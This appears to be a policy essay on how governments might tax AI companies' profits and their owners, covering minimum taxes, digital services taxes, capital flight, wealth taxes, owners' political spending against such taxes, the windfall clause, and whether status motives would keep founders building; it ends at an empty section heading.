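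Ireland can still collect its own top-up from American companies. But other countries can no longer collect the shortfall when a haven collects nothing, or when an American firm pays less than 15% at home. Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all pay far less than that by Ramzanali's count, though much of the gap is postponed tax, which mostly counts as paid under the minimum tax rules. Zorka Milin, who works for a coalition against financial secrecy, told the International Bar Association that the deal "simultaneously waters down and preserves" the minimum tax.

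### Taxes based on where customers are

An AI firm can transfer ownership of its model to Bermuda, but it can't move its customers there. The OECD talks also produced Pillar One, a plan to tax some profit where the customers are. The Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* explains that the old rules would still apply to a very large company's profit up to 10% of its revenue. Countries would divide the right to tax a quarter of the rest according to the company's sales in each.

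Under Pillar One, if a company had $100 billion of revenue and $40 billion of profit, countries would share the right to tax $7.5 billion, a quarter of the $30 billion of profit above 10% of revenue. If a tenth of its sales were in France, the French government could tax $750 million, which at 25% would bring in about $190 million. Pillar One has stalled, mainly over American objections.

More than a dozen countries have instead brought in digital services taxes, which take a few percent of what large technology companies earn from local users. Because they tax revenue, they raise money even from a company that shifts all its profit abroad or has none. But a 3% tax would wipe out the profit of a company that kept only 3 cents of each dollar. Companies can also pass these taxes on. When Britain introduced a 2% tax in 2020, Amazon raised the fees it charged British sellers by 2%.

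On 26 June 2026 Trump threatened an immediate 100% tariff on all goods from any country that imposes a digital services tax on American companies, and said the tariff would override trade deals (Xinhua, *Trump vows 100-pct tariff on countries imposing digital services tax*, 2026). The EU, which had ratified a trade deal with the United States the day before, refused to back down (Stan, *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes*, 2026). The threat may be weaker than it sounds, because in February the Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs Trump had imposed on almost every country, and the law used to replace them allows tariffs for only 150 days.

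### Data centres, power and staff

A data centre stays where it is, but the chips inside soon need replacing. If they lose 30% of their value each year and the owner installs every replacement abroad, about a third of the chips' original value remains in the country after three years.

Trammell and Patel expect such moves to get faster. Suppose an owner has $100 of capital in each of two countries and reinvests all returns in the one with the lower tax. If capital earns 5% a year, the low-tax country will hold twice as much of the owner's capital as the other after about eight years. If capital earns 100%, which might be possible once robots build robots, that will take about seven months.

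Some investment stays in place today because it needs skilled workers, and people care more about where they live than about where their money is. Factories that needed no workers could go almost anywhere, including international waters and space. American firms are already building data centres in the Gulf for its oil, not its workforce. Trammell and Patel conclude that the tax rate on capital that raises the most money will probably be lower than it is today, as long as countries compete for investment.

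For now, the wait for electricity slows firms that want to move abroad. The $100 million data centre described earlier earns $22 million a year above the normal return. If building it abroad meant a year's delay that the owner could never make up, the owner would lose that $22 million. A one-off 10% tax on the centre costs only $10 million, so the owner would pay it. But the same tax charged every year for five years costs $50 million, and the owner would build abroad to avoid it.

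Taxing chips is therefore better than taxing profits while the tax is modest and good sites are scarce. But unlike a tax on rent, a chip tax discourages investment, and its advantage over a profit tax would shrink as construction sped up.

A government could also charge for chips before they reach a data centre, since so few companies make them. In August 2025, Nvidia agreed to give the American government 15% of its revenue from certain sales to China. The deal may not survive a legal challenge, because the Constitution bans taxes on exports. *AI 2040: Plan A* (Larsen and colleagues, 2026) is more ambitious. It would have countries jointly cap the production of robots and computing hardware, auction permits to build them, and pay the proceeds to citizens. Growiec and colleagues point out that this would be harder to evade than a tax, because companies would pay before they built anything.

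Growiec and colleagues also consider taxing land, which can't move, and electricity, which is already metered. Land and other natural resources earn only about 5% of world income. If the American share were the same, taxing away all of that income in the $60 trillion economy would raise $3 trillion, compared with $8.1 trillion from the 30% tax on AI firms.

### Owners

Shareholders can't avoid a tax on the company by emigrating. Nvidia owes the same profits tax whether its shareholders live in Texas or Monaco. Moving does affect taxes on their personal wealth and on their gains from selling shares.

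The best evidence on whether owners would move comes from Sweden and Denmark, which have both abolished their wealth taxes. *Taxing Top Wealth* (Jakobsen, Kleven, Kolsrud and colleagues, 2024) found that raising the top wealth tax rate by one percentage point reduces the number of wealthy taxpayers by about 2% in the long run. Businesses shrank when their owners left, but so few owners left that the effect on the whole economy was small.

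Norway still has a wealth tax, and raised its top rate to 1.1% in 2022. The newspaper Dagens Næringsliv counted more than 30 very rich people who left that year, more than in the previous 13 years combined. One was Kjell Inge Røkke, among the richest people in the country. Thirty people are a tiny fraction of those who pay the tax, but the share of taxpayers who leave can understate the lost revenue when a few people own so much. If ten founders held half of all taxable wealth in equal shares, losing one would cost 5% of the revenue.

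The rich seem to change the wealth they report more readily than where they live. Brülhart and colleagues (2022) studied wealth taxes in Switzerland, where each canton sets its own rate. They found that cutting the rate by one percentage point raised reported wealth by at least 43% after six years, and that only about a quarter of the increase came from people moving. They suspected that much of the rest was evasion, because Swiss banks don't report their customers' wealth to the tax office. Shares in a listed AI firm would be harder to hide.

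Governments can also charge an exit tax, which treats people who emigrate as if they had sold their shares when they left. If a founder's shares cost almost nothing and are worth $10 billion, a 38% exit tax, roughly Norway's rate, comes to $3.8 billion. Norway used to cancel the bill if the owner stayed away for five years without selling. It ended that in 2022, and owners who leave must now pay within 12 years. An exit tax raises little from founders who leave before their shares are worth much.

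The United States taxes its citizens wherever they live, so an American billionaire would have to give up citizenship to escape a federal tax. Anyone worth more than $2 million who gives up citizenship owes an exit tax. Moving to another state is much easier, which matters for California's billionaire tax (*Would the owners block the tax?*).

### Which countries would collect

If the United States taxes its AI firms and pays the money to Americans, a call-centre worker in Manila who loses a job to an American model gets nothing, even though some of the money comes from Philippine customers. The Windfall Trust, a non-profit that works on sharing the gains from AI, notes that Google pays over 80% of its corporate tax in the United States but gets less than half of its revenue there.

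Poor countries would also lose their usual way of catching up. For about 75 years they have grown faster than rich ones on average, because imported machines make underused workers far more productive. Trammell and Patel expect this catch-up to slow or stop once machines don't need workers. Selling minerals wouldn't make up for the loss, since natural resources earn only a small share of world income and foreigners own many of them, including about half of South Africa's.

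The Windfall Trust proposes a progressive global corporate tax, built from the two OECD plans. Countries would gradually raise the minimum rate for the largest and most profitable companies, perhaps to 25%. They would also gradually raise the share of very high profits that they divide among themselves according to where sales are made, from a quarter to as much as a half. The OECD estimated that the 15% minimum would raise between $155 billion and $190 billion a year. The Windfall Trust roughly estimates that a 25% minimum would raise at least $400 billion a year, or $50 for each person in the world.

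AI could make the profits much larger, but most of the extra minimum tax would still go to havens and the firms' home countries. Only the second change sends money to customers' countries, and it favours rich ones. India has about 18% of the world's people and less than 4% of its output. If its share of sales matched its share of output, Indians would get about a fifth of what an equal split per person would give them.

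Trammell and Patel want a global tax on capital itself, with higher rates on larger fortunes. A flat tax with the revenue paid out equally would still let ownership concentrate among those who saved most, and they think wide ownership of capital helps to keep political power widely shared. They would tax large inheritances most heavily, because people seem to care less about their heirs' money than their own, so the tax should discourage less saving.

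### Could a few states enforce it?

The minimum tax is a way to enforce a global rule without a global government. A tax haven gains little by refusing to collect it, because another country collects it instead. But this depends on the cooperation of the companies' home countries, and the American exemption has removed this backstop for most of the leading AI firms. Other governments could threaten to keep those firms out of their markets, but they would risk tariffs and the loss of access to the best AI.

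Trammell and Patel worry about a country that refuses to join. Havens are small today because they have few workers, so other countries lose little by sanctioning them. Under full automation, a haven could grow through capital alone. If a country with 1% of world output doubled its economy every year while the rest grew by 5%, it would be larger than all the others combined in just over seven years. If it grew by 10% a year and the rest by 3%, that would take about 70 years.

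This haven would need chips, though, and the most advanced ones come from a handful of companies in countries with close ties to the United States. The United States already restricts their export to China. If the two countries agreed on a tax, they could probably stop a small country from undercutting it, at least until that country could make its own chips and robots. Trammell and Patel hope that AI will make cheating easier to detect and promises easier to keep, but they call that hope "tenuous".

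Concentration makes the tax easier to collect for the countries where the firms are. American officials would have only a few sets of accounts to audit, and most of the owners are US citizens, whom they can tax wherever they live. Other countries would find the tax harder to collect, since the US government can cancel most of it by refusing to take part. The two governments best able to enforce a global tax would also have the least need to share the proceeds.

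Some countries are looking for a forum where the United States has less power. Law360's *Nations Defend UN Tax Pact Requiring Treaty Renegotiations* reports that some governments support a United Nations tax convention that would require members to rewrite their existing treaties. The convention could change which countries have the right to tax a multinational's profits, but only among those that sign.

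### What a country without AI firms can do alone

A value-added tax is the safest choice. A government can charge it on foreign AI services and on everything else people buy, and because it treats local and foreign sellers alike, it is harder to attack as a tax on American companies. But a country's own shoppers bear most of it, so while it can move money from rich residents to poor ones, it brings in little from the foreign owners of the AI.

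A digital services tax can reach those owners if the firm can't raise its prices in response. Growiec and colleagues mention a version in which each company gives shares to a public fund in proportion to its sales in the country. That would give people a lasting stake, though Washington would probably object to it at least as strongly as to a cash tax.

Governments can also buy shares without anybody's permission, as Norway does, but it is expensive. A fund that pays out 5% a year would need $120,000 per person to replace $6,000 a year in lost wages. If AI made the shares ten times more valuable, $12,000 per person invested beforehand would be enough, but that is still two years' wages, and the fund would have to buy before other investors expected the boom.

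Foreign shareholders also have no vote on American taxes. The Sanders bill would halve a Kenyan or Norwegian public fund's stake in Nvidia, and Kenyans and Norwegians would get none of the payments.

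## Would the owners block the tax?

Owners who stay in the country can still avoid a tax by blocking the law. They have more money to spend on politics than anyone else, and AI would add to it. The public would meanwhile have less to bargain with, and may be too weak to get the tax passed by the time they need it. A strike at a port costs the owner nothing if machines unload the ships. Engineers can't threaten to leave if no employer needs engineers. A government that collects little tax from wages also loses little revenue when wages fall.

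### The intelligence curse

In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that governments look after ordinary people because these people bring in money as workers and taxpayers, and because they can threaten a ruler's hold on power by voting or rebelling. A government that relies on wage taxes gains from schools, roads and fair courts because these make people more productive. If AI did the work, that gain would disappear. Parents might still want human teachers, but the state would have no financial reason to pay for them.

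Drago and Laine compare this future with countries that depend on oil or minerals. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned just over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and autocrats had ruled both since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths among young children fell from 159 to 9 per 1,000 births in Oman and from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea, where most people still live in extreme poverty.

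The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog think rulers spend oil money on their people when they fear losing power. Oman's sultan, for example, faced an armed rebellion when he took over in 1970. Drago and Laine expect AI to replace people in armies and government offices as well as in ordinary jobs, which would make rulers much less afraid of rebellion. But people can vote without a job, and Norway, which was a democracy long before it found oil, shares its oil money widely.

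The argument also applies to the tax itself. Drago and Laine suggest watching where a government's money comes from. Company taxes supplied 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, while oil supplies about 30% of Norway's and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. In the $60 trillion economy described earlier, a 30% tax on AI firms would supply roughly two thirds of federal revenue. A government that relied on the firms for that much money would have a strong reason not to upset them. It would depend less on them if it taxed all capital income, or taxed spending.

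### California's billionaire tax

In November 2026 Californians voted on Proposition 40, which would have charged a one-time 5% tax on the wealth of residents worth more than $1 billion, many of them in technology. SEIU-UHW, a union of healthcare workers, expected it to raise $100 billion, mostly to replace federal healthcare money that the state was losing.

California voters rejected a measure to tax billionaires' wealth by 52.8% to 47.2%. Hwang (2026), in *It's official*, put the billionaires' spending against it at $378 million. Opponents raised about ten times as much as supporters, and Google co-founder Sergey Brin gave more than $100 million, according to ABC News' *California voters reject measure to tax the wealth of billionaires* (2026).

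The billionaires' campaign against the tax cost less than 0.4% of the $100 billion they stood to lose, so it was worth the money if it cut the chance of the tax passing by half a percentage point. Someone worth $200 billion would have owed $10 billion. The tax was expected to raise about $2,500 for each Californian, which would have come as public services, so few people had a reason to give much to support the tax.

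The billionaires also paid for rival measures, two of which reached the ballot. Kiernan (2026), in *California Voters Pass Ban on Wealth Taxes*, reported that these measures forced the union to spend most of its money early, on gathering signatures. This left it little money to answer advertisements that called the tax a step towards taxing ordinary people's retirement accounts.

Voters rejected one of the rival measures but passed the other, Proposition 42, with just over 51% of the vote. It bans new state taxes on owning shares, business interests, intellectual property and other personal property, but doesn't affect real estate or existing income taxes (The Jerusalem Post, *California voters pass ban on new personal property taxes*). Billionaires gave $159 million to the campaign, whose advertisements presented the measure as protection for pensions (Yu, Hwang and Kuang, 2026, *California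 billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections*). Legislators can't override the ban. The union plans to try again in 2028, but Californians would first have to repeal the ban in another statewide vote. Congress could still pass a federal wealth tax.

The same voters approved Proposition 3. It makes permanent an extra tax on incomes above $371,000 that Californians first passed in 2012 (Jones, 2026, *Billions on the line for schools as voters decide Prop. 3*). ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026) reports that Washington state voters upheld a 9.9% tax on household income above $1 million, and that Colorado adopted an 8.4% rate above the same threshold. Spending on those two votes was tiny compared with California's.

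It is hard to tell how much of the difference was due to money. Proposition 3 continued a familiar tax for schools and charged nobody $10 billion. Proposition 40 was new, and billionaires were not its only opponents. Governor Gavin Newsom, Planned Parenthood and the state's medical association also opposed it, partly because they feared that rich taxpayers would leave. Brin and Larry Page, Google's other founder, had begun to cut their ties with the state.

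Big spenders lost many other races that night. *This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Elon Musk spent more than $200 million to help elect Ken Paxton to the Senate in Texas, and Paxton lost by about ten points. Spending is probably more effective against a ballot measure than for a candidate, because opponents only need to make voters doubt the details, and voters have no party label to guide them.

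### Australia's mining tax

In Australia, mining companies fought a tax that the government had already announced. In May 2010 Kevin Rudd's Labor government proposed a Resource Super Profits Tax of 40% on mining profit above a normal return, which it set at the interest rate on long-term government bonds, then about 6%. The government would also have covered 40% of the losses on failed projects and refunded the royalties that companies paid to the states. It expected the tax to raise A$12 billion in its first two years, starting in July 2012.

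The design resembled Norway's. Mining companies objected that nobody opens a mine for a 6% return. The government answered that investors need a lower return when the state carries 40% of the risk. This was right in theory but hard to explain in an advertisement, and investors doubted that a future government would refund their losses. The tax would also have applied to existing mines built under the old rules.

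The industry spent about A$22 million on advertising in under two months, less than 0.2% of the A$12 billion at stake. The government planned a A$38 million campaign of its own. In June two of Australia's richest people, Gina Rinehart and Andrew Forrest, spoke at a rally against the tax in Perth.

On 24 June Labor's members of parliament replaced Rudd with Julia Gillard. The mining tax was one reason, but Rudd's popularity had already dropped after he shelved a carbon trading scheme in April. Gillard stopped the government's advertisements and the miners suspended theirs. Eight days later she announced a new tax that her government had negotiated with the three largest companies, BHP Billiton, Rio Tinto and Xstrata.

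| | Proposal of May 2010 | Tax that began in July 2012 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minerals | Nearly all | Iron ore and coal |
| Rate on profit above the normal return | 40% | 22.5%, after an allowance |
| Normal return | Bond rate | Bond rate plus 7 percentage points |
| Losses on a failed project | Government covers 40% | Company can only set them against later profits |

Suppose a mine cost A$1 billion, earns A$200 million a year and pays A$25 million in royalties, and the bond rate is 6%. The first tax would be 40% of A$140 million, or A$56 million, leaving the federal government A$31 million after it refunds the royalties. The second would be 22.5% of A$70 million, or about A$16 million. That is less than the royalties, so the federal government would get nothing.

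Large companies could also value their existing mines at the market price of May 2010 and deduct that value over time. That price already reflected the mining boom, so the deductions offset much of the profit the government had wanted to tax.

The 2012 budget forecast A$3 billion for the first year, but the tax raised about A$200 million. Iron ore prices had fallen, and some states had raised their royalties, which the federal government had agreed to credit against the tax. Tony Abbott's coalition won the 2013 election after promising to abolish the tax, and parliament repealed it in September 2014.

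### What AI companies spend on politics

So far AI companies and their owners have spent most of their political money on regulation, not tax. AI developers, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups before the 2026 midterm elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). Some of it went to super PACs, which may spend without limit on elections, and some to groups that don't have to name their donors. The AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). Nvidia earned that much in less than three hours in autumn 2026.

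The money came from two rival networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation, and its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First, which Anthropic supports, wants stronger safeguards. In a New York primary, Public First spent about $15 million supporting Alex Bores, who helped write the state's AI safety law, and Leading the Future spent more than $8 million opposing him. Bores lost to another candidate who campaigned on AI safety.

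The most Leading the Future spent on a competitive race in November was $4.8 million for a Republican senator in South Carolina. Her opponent called her "Data Center Darline", and she lost. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that AI super PACs had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races by late October. In the same month, Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

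Campaign spending may still influence politicians between elections. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) argues that cryptocurrency committees get much of their influence in Congress from lawmakers' fear of them, which the November defeats have weakened. Lobbying doesn't depend on winning races. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier (POGO, *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*). Meta spent another $5.9 million (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*).

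A serious attempt to tax AI firms would probably draw far more opposition spending. If the firms' owners spent the same share of their expected tax as California's billionaires did, they would spend about $26 billion opposing the $7 trillion Sanders bill. Total spending on the 2024 federal elections was around $15 billion.

### Owners who would rather pay

Some owners favour higher taxes, and Dario Amodei's warning about a tax designed by a mob gives the others a selfish reason to agree.

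Suppose an owner worth $10 billion thinks there is a 30% chance that voters will one day take half of that. The expected loss is $1.5 billion. A 5% tax now would cost $500 million. If it cut the chance of losing half the remaining wealth to 10%, the expected loss from that would be $475 million. The total would be $975 million, so the owner would be better off accepting the tax.

The argument fails if the owner has a cheaper way to make the later tax less likely. Proposition 42 was one, because it made future wealth taxes harder to pass and cost a tiny fraction of what Proposition 40 would have. Owners have no similarly quick route at the federal level, since amending the constitution takes two thirds of both houses of Congress and three quarters of the states. Amodei's warning should therefore carry more weight there. But it also depends on owners believing that voters can pass a harsh tax,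 and the result in California gives them less reason to.

Few billionaires publicly took Amodei's side in California. One exception was Tom Steyer, a former hedge fund manager who endorsed the tax while running for governor. In May 2026, Axios quoted Newsom as saying that the pitchforks were already here, but he still opposed the tax.

Another reply is that a state can compel a few firms more easily than millions of taxpayers. AI firms need permits, electricity, export licences and courts that enforce their contracts, and officials can watch a handful of them closely. But a few firms can also organise more easily. In Australia, three mining companies negotiated a tax for their whole industry, and smaller miners complained that it favoured the large ones.

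### The windfall clause

AI firms could also commit to sharing their gains before anyone knows which of them will win. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed this in *The Windfall Clause* (2019). A firm that signs the clause would promise to donate part of any profits so large that only a transformative breakthrough in AI could produce them, for the broad benefit of humanity.

O'Keefe and colleagues illustrate the clause with bands, like those of an income tax, based on the firm's profit as a share of world output. The firm owes nothing on profit up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on the part between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on the part between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above that. The table applies these bands to a world output of $120 trillion and a population of eight billion.

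| One firm's yearly profit | Share of world output | Donation | Per person in the world |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $261 billion (Nvidia's pace in autumn 2026) | 0.2% | $1.4 billion | $0.18 |
| $1.2 trillion | 1% | $10.8 billion | $1.35 |
| $6 trillion | 5% | $971 billion | $121 |
| $24 trillion | 20% | $8.2 trillion | $1,021 |

The bands apply to each firm separately, so the clause raises a large sum only if one firm earns far more than the others. A firm with $6 trillion of profit would donate $971 billion, but five firms with $1.2 trillion each would donate $54 billion in total.

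Signing early is cheap because most firms will never reach the higher bands. A firm with a 1% chance of earning $6 trillion gives up $9.7 billion on average by signing, but if it waited until it was earning that much, the same promise would cost $971 billion. Signing might also win the firm favour with its staff and governments.

In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) model firms racing to develop powerful AI. They find that firms gain from joining a windfall clause in a wide range of cases, especially when the race is more dangerous, and rarely want to withdraw even after they learn how capable their rivals are. This is encouraging evidence about firms that are still competing, but a firm that has already won has much more to gain from breaking its promise. The result also requires firms to believe that the promises are credible.

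The clause would be weakest at that point. Shareholders could press the company to dispute what counts as profit, or to move the business into a company that had not signed the clause. The recipients would have to sue a firm that might be richer than most governments, in a country whose budget might depend on that firm.

OpenAI has already changed one such arrangement. In 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money, and anything above that would have gone to its non-profit parent. In October 2025 it removed the cap and gave investors ordinary shares, while the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company. By some measures the foundation did well, since its stake is already valuable. But the public has no claim on the shares and has to rely on the foundation to spend money well. In May 2026 the foundation committed $250 million to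 help workers and communities cope with AI.

A company can break a promise to share future profits more easily than it can take back shares it has already handed over. A public fund that received shares early would own part of the winning company without having to collect anything from it later.

### Timing, ballot design and the size of the bill

Governments have done best when they taxed an industry before it had much to lose, or soon after winning an election in which they had promised the tax. Australia began taxing offshore petroleum profits at 40% in the 1980s, at first only for newer projects, and the tax is still in place. Britain's Labour Party promised a windfall tax on privatised utilities in its 1997 manifesto, and Gordon Brown, the finance minister, announced the details two months after the election. Rudd announced the mining tax two years before it was due to start and a few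 months before an election, which gave the mining companies time to fight it when the government was most vulnerable.

A tax passed soon would cost AI developers less than one passed after they become rich. But voters may not see the need for it while most people still have jobs. A favourable electorate isn't enough either. Proposition 40 lost, and Wesley Hussey, a political scientist in Sacramento, told the Associated Press that Democrats were unlikely to get as good an electorate again soon.

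The votes in California, Washington and Colorado suggest that a tax on high incomes is easier to pass than a tax on what people own. A tax on AI firms' profits is closer to an income tax, and opponents would find it harder to present as a threat to retirement accounts, although pension funds own shares in the firms. A broad profits tax would spread the cost across many more companies, so each would have less reason to fund a campaign against it, but the campaign could recruit far more allies.

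Cutting the rate would not stop the owners from fighting the tax. In June the California union offered to reduce its tax from 5% to 2%, and Newsom's office rejected that version too. The union estimated that a 2% tax would have raised about $40 billion. If the billionaires had spent the same $378 million against it, they would still have spent less than 1% of that amount.

A law could instead start with a low rate that rises automatically as AI firms' profits grow, as the windfall clause does. The owners would pay little at first, and the public would not have to win another vote after losing its bargaining power. The schedule would need protection from repeal, perhaps in a constitution, which is how Alaska protects the money in its oil fund. Australia's parliament ended its mining tax by an ordinary vote 26 months after the tax began.

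## Would status and fame take the place of money?

California's billionaires spent $378 million to defeat a 5% tax, so they care about money. But one argument for taxing AI firms heavily is that their owners would keep building anyway, because they also want status and fame. Critics of payments to everyone make a different argument about status, and both could be true. They say that once everybody has enough money, people will compete for fame, influence and the best addresses, which no tax can share out.

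### Do inventors work for money?

Innovators keep very little of what their work is worth to other people. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators since the Second World War had captured 2.2% of the total benefit, after subtracting the cost of innovating. As Boudreaux (2004) put it in *What a Bargain!*, society pays $2.20 for every $100 of benefit.

Marginal Revolution's *The returns from innovation* (2004) suggested that fame partly makes up for innovators' low pay, while Nordhaus suggested that innovators are too optimistic. People who work for fame have little reason to care about a tax on profits, but people who wrongly expect to become billionaires do. The 2.2% figure fits either explanation, so it isn't evidence that people would work for fame alone.

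The figure does show that everyone else could lose a lot if a tax discouraged innovators. A 30% tax on innovators' rewards would collect 66 cents for every $100 of benefit, so everyone else would get $98.46 instead of $97.80. If the tax prevented more than about 0.7% of innovation, everyone else would be worse off. This assumes that nobody else would have come up with the lost inventions later, and that the tax falls only on rewards for innovation, although some of AI firms' profits come from market power.

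There is good evidence that taxes reduce invention. *Taxation and Innovation in the Twentieth Century* (Akcigit, Grigsby and colleagues, 2021) tracked Americans who had patented inventions since 1920 and compared states as their tax rates changed. A state might cut taxes because its economy is booming, which would make tax cuts look more effective than they are. To avoid this bias, the study also used changes in federal tax law, which no single state controls, and compared inventors in different tax brackets in the same state and year.

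Suppose a rise in personal income tax leaves inventors with 63 cents of each extra dollar instead of 70, a fall of 10%. By the study's estimates, a typical inventor would produce about 8% fewer patents, and the state would lose 8% to 18% of its patents. If companies kept 10% less of their profit, the state would lose 13% to 28%. The average quality of the patents, measured by how often later patents cite them, would hardly change.

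A national tax on profits would probably reduce invention less than the state figures suggest, because almost all of the loss from state corporate taxes came from invention moving to other states. Inventors who worked for companies produced only about 5% fewer patents when companies kept 10% less of their profits, and independent inventors didn't measurably respond.

If the same pattern held for much larger taxes, a new tax that took 30% of what companies now keep would cut their inventors' patents by about 16%. This estimate goes far beyond the evidence, because states typically changed their corporate rates by only 1.5 to 2 percentage points. The study also can't show whether inventors would produce the other 84% of patents because of fame, curiosity or the money that was left.

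Taxes could also affect who becomes an inventor. *Do Tax Cuts Produce More Einsteins?* (Bell, Chetty and colleagues, 2019) linked 1.2 million American inventors to their tax records. The best-paid 1% earned more than 22% of all inventors' income. The study then modelled how people choose between inventing and an ordinary job, and calculated how much innovation a 40% tax on inventors' income would prevent, giving better inventions more weight.

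| What decides an inventor's income | Attitude to risk | Innovation lost to a 40% tax |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ability, which people know in advance | Makes no difference | 12.5% |
| Mostly luck | People dislike risk | 9.4% |
| Mostly luck | People don't mind risk | 70.5% |

When people know their own ability, the number of inventors is proportional to (1 − τ)^β, and innovation to (1 − τ)^(β − 1). τ is the tax rate, and β is lower when inventors' incomes are more unequal. The tax records suggest a β of 1.26. A 40% tax would then reduce the number of inventors by 48% but innovation by only 12.5%, because the least gifted inventors would leave.

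When luck decides who succeeds, people who dislike risk hardly respond to the tax, because it mainly takes money from them when they are already rich. Bell and colleagues reason that people who choose such risky careers must partly want something other than money. That could be fame, but it could equally be enjoyment of the work. The researchers say they have no direct evidence for their model's predictions, and the model leaves out how hard people work once they have chosen a career.

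The economist Charles Jones, who studies effort in *Taxing Top Incomes in a World of Ideas* (2022), is much more worried about high taxes. Everyone can use an idea at the same time, so when entrepreneurs work less, other people lose income too. Raising the top American tax rate from 50% to 75% would bring in about 2.5% of GDP if nobody changed their behaviour, but in Jones's model it would lower GDP per person by about 7% in the long run. Giving all the money to the poorer half of the population would raise their incomes by about 5%, which would not make up for the 7% fall.

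In the model, the top tax rate that raises the most money is 91% if the effect on ideas is ignored and 65% if it is counted. Counting that effect, the rate that is best for workers is only 9%, though other assumptions put it anywhere from −26% (a subsidy) to 50%. Jones doesn't recommend any of these rates, because the model leaves out too much. The results depend on how much less entrepreneurs work when they keep less of what they earn, and the desire for fame could weaken that response. If the response were half as strong, the tax would reduce GDP by about 3.6% instead of 7%, and the poorer half would gain from it.

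### Founders and investors

Fame might keep a founder working, but data centres still need investors' money. Anthropic's $895 billion of commitments are far more than its founders could cover with their own money. A pension fund that owns a thousandth of an AI firm gets no fame from it, and will put its money elsewhere if the return is too low. Investors can also spread their money over many firms, so they resemble the people in Bell and colleagues' model who don't mind risk and who respond most to the tax.

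The fame argument therefore supports a heavy tax on rent, but not on all profit. A founder who mainly wants fame could give up much of the rent and keep working, but investors would still need a normal return.

OpenAI's old cap on its first investors' returns worked much like a tax on rent. Someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. If the stake would otherwise have been worth $5 billion, the cap took 80% of it. Investors accepted those terms but later wanted better ones, and OpenAI has since removed the cap. Scott Alexander's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* (Astral Codex Ten) quotes one who hoped for a traditional investment "so we're not capped on our upside". This is only one company, but its history suggests that investors will accept a very high cap on their profits when a firm is young and press to remove it once it might matter.

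Founders who want influence may also care more about voting power in their companies than money. The Sanders bill would give the government half the votes in each large AI company, which might discourage them more than an equally expensive cash tax.

### When AI does the inventing

All of this evidence is about human inventors and entrepreneurs. Trammell and Patel argue that under full automation, machines would do the hard work and entrepreneurship, so people would no longer need to be rewarded for them. Jones's objection to high taxes would then mostly disappear, but a tax on capital could still slow growth because somebody would still have to pay for the machines.

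Mowshowitz objects that a tax may change what work owners give their robots, even if the robots work just as hard. Suppose an owner's computers could earn $300 million a year in profit from customers. The owner could instead use them for a year to design a space mission that carries the owner's name. Without a tax, the mission costs $300 million in lost profit. With a 50% tax on profit, it costs $150 million, because the government would have taken the other half.

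The tax halves what it costs an owner to gain fame, so an owner who wants fame might keep building while paying less and less tax. A tax on spending could apply to the space mission, but officials would have to decide whether the mission was a vanity project or an investment. Nobody knows how many owners would behave this way.

### What equal payments cannot share

A positional good is one whose value depends on how its owner ranks against other people. The economist Fred Hirsch introduced the term in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) and compared the competition for such goods to a crowd in which everyone stands on tiptoe and nobody sees any better. Robert Frank, another economist, argued that rank matters much more for some things than for others. People tend to judge their house by their neighbours' houses, for example, but a long holiday is pleasant even if other people have longer ones.

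There is some evidence that people care about rank. In a survey published in 1998, Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked staff and students at Harvard's school of public health whether they would rather earn $50,000 while others earned $25,000, or $100,000 while others earned $200,000. About half chose the lower income, though they might have chosen differently if the choice had been real.

An auction can illustrate how equal payments affect a positional good. Suppose three people bid to rent the only house on a beach for a year. Ana has an income of $900,000 from capital and will spend up to a tenth of it on the house. Ben has an income of $300,000 and will also spend up to a tenth. Cara has no income, but she loves the sea and would spend half of any income she had. The highest bidder pays just over the second-highest bidder's limit.

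| | Ana's limit | Ben's limit | Cara's limit | Who gets the house | Price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No payments | $90,000 | $30,000 | $0 | Ana | $30,000 |
| $60,000 each, with no tax on Ana or Ben | $96,000 | $36,000 | $30,000 | Ana | $36,000 |
| A 50% income tax, shared equally | $65,000 | $35,000 | $100,000 | Cara | $65,000 |

If everyone gets $60,000 more, Ana still gets the house, and the landlord gets an extra $6,000. Cara is much better off, because she can now pay for food and a home somewhere else. If the money comes from taxing Ana and Ben, the gap between the bidders narrows, and Cara can win because she wants the house most. But two people still go without it, because there is only one house.

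The government can also tax the landlord. *Taxation and the Vanishing Labor Market in the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2020) points out that taxing land doesn't reduce the amount of land, whereas taxing buildings discourages construction. If $50,000 of Cara's $65,000 pays for the location rather than the building, an 80% land tax would recover $40,000 to share out. The government could also buy the beach and open it to everyone, though it would be more crowded.

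Competition for the best addresses could become fierce without making ordinary housing unaffordable. Trammell and Patel expect the very rich to bid up the most beautiful beaches but to have no interest in ordinary family homes around Kansas City. They note that the price of the median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana.

Fame is harder to share than land because it consists of other people's attention. If everyone spent two hours a day watching strangers perform, the average person would receive only two viewer-hours of attention a day. A performer with 10 million viewer-hours a day would have as much attention as five million average people. Payments could help more people become performers but couldn't give everyone a large audience.

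### Thompson and Alexander on life after scarcity

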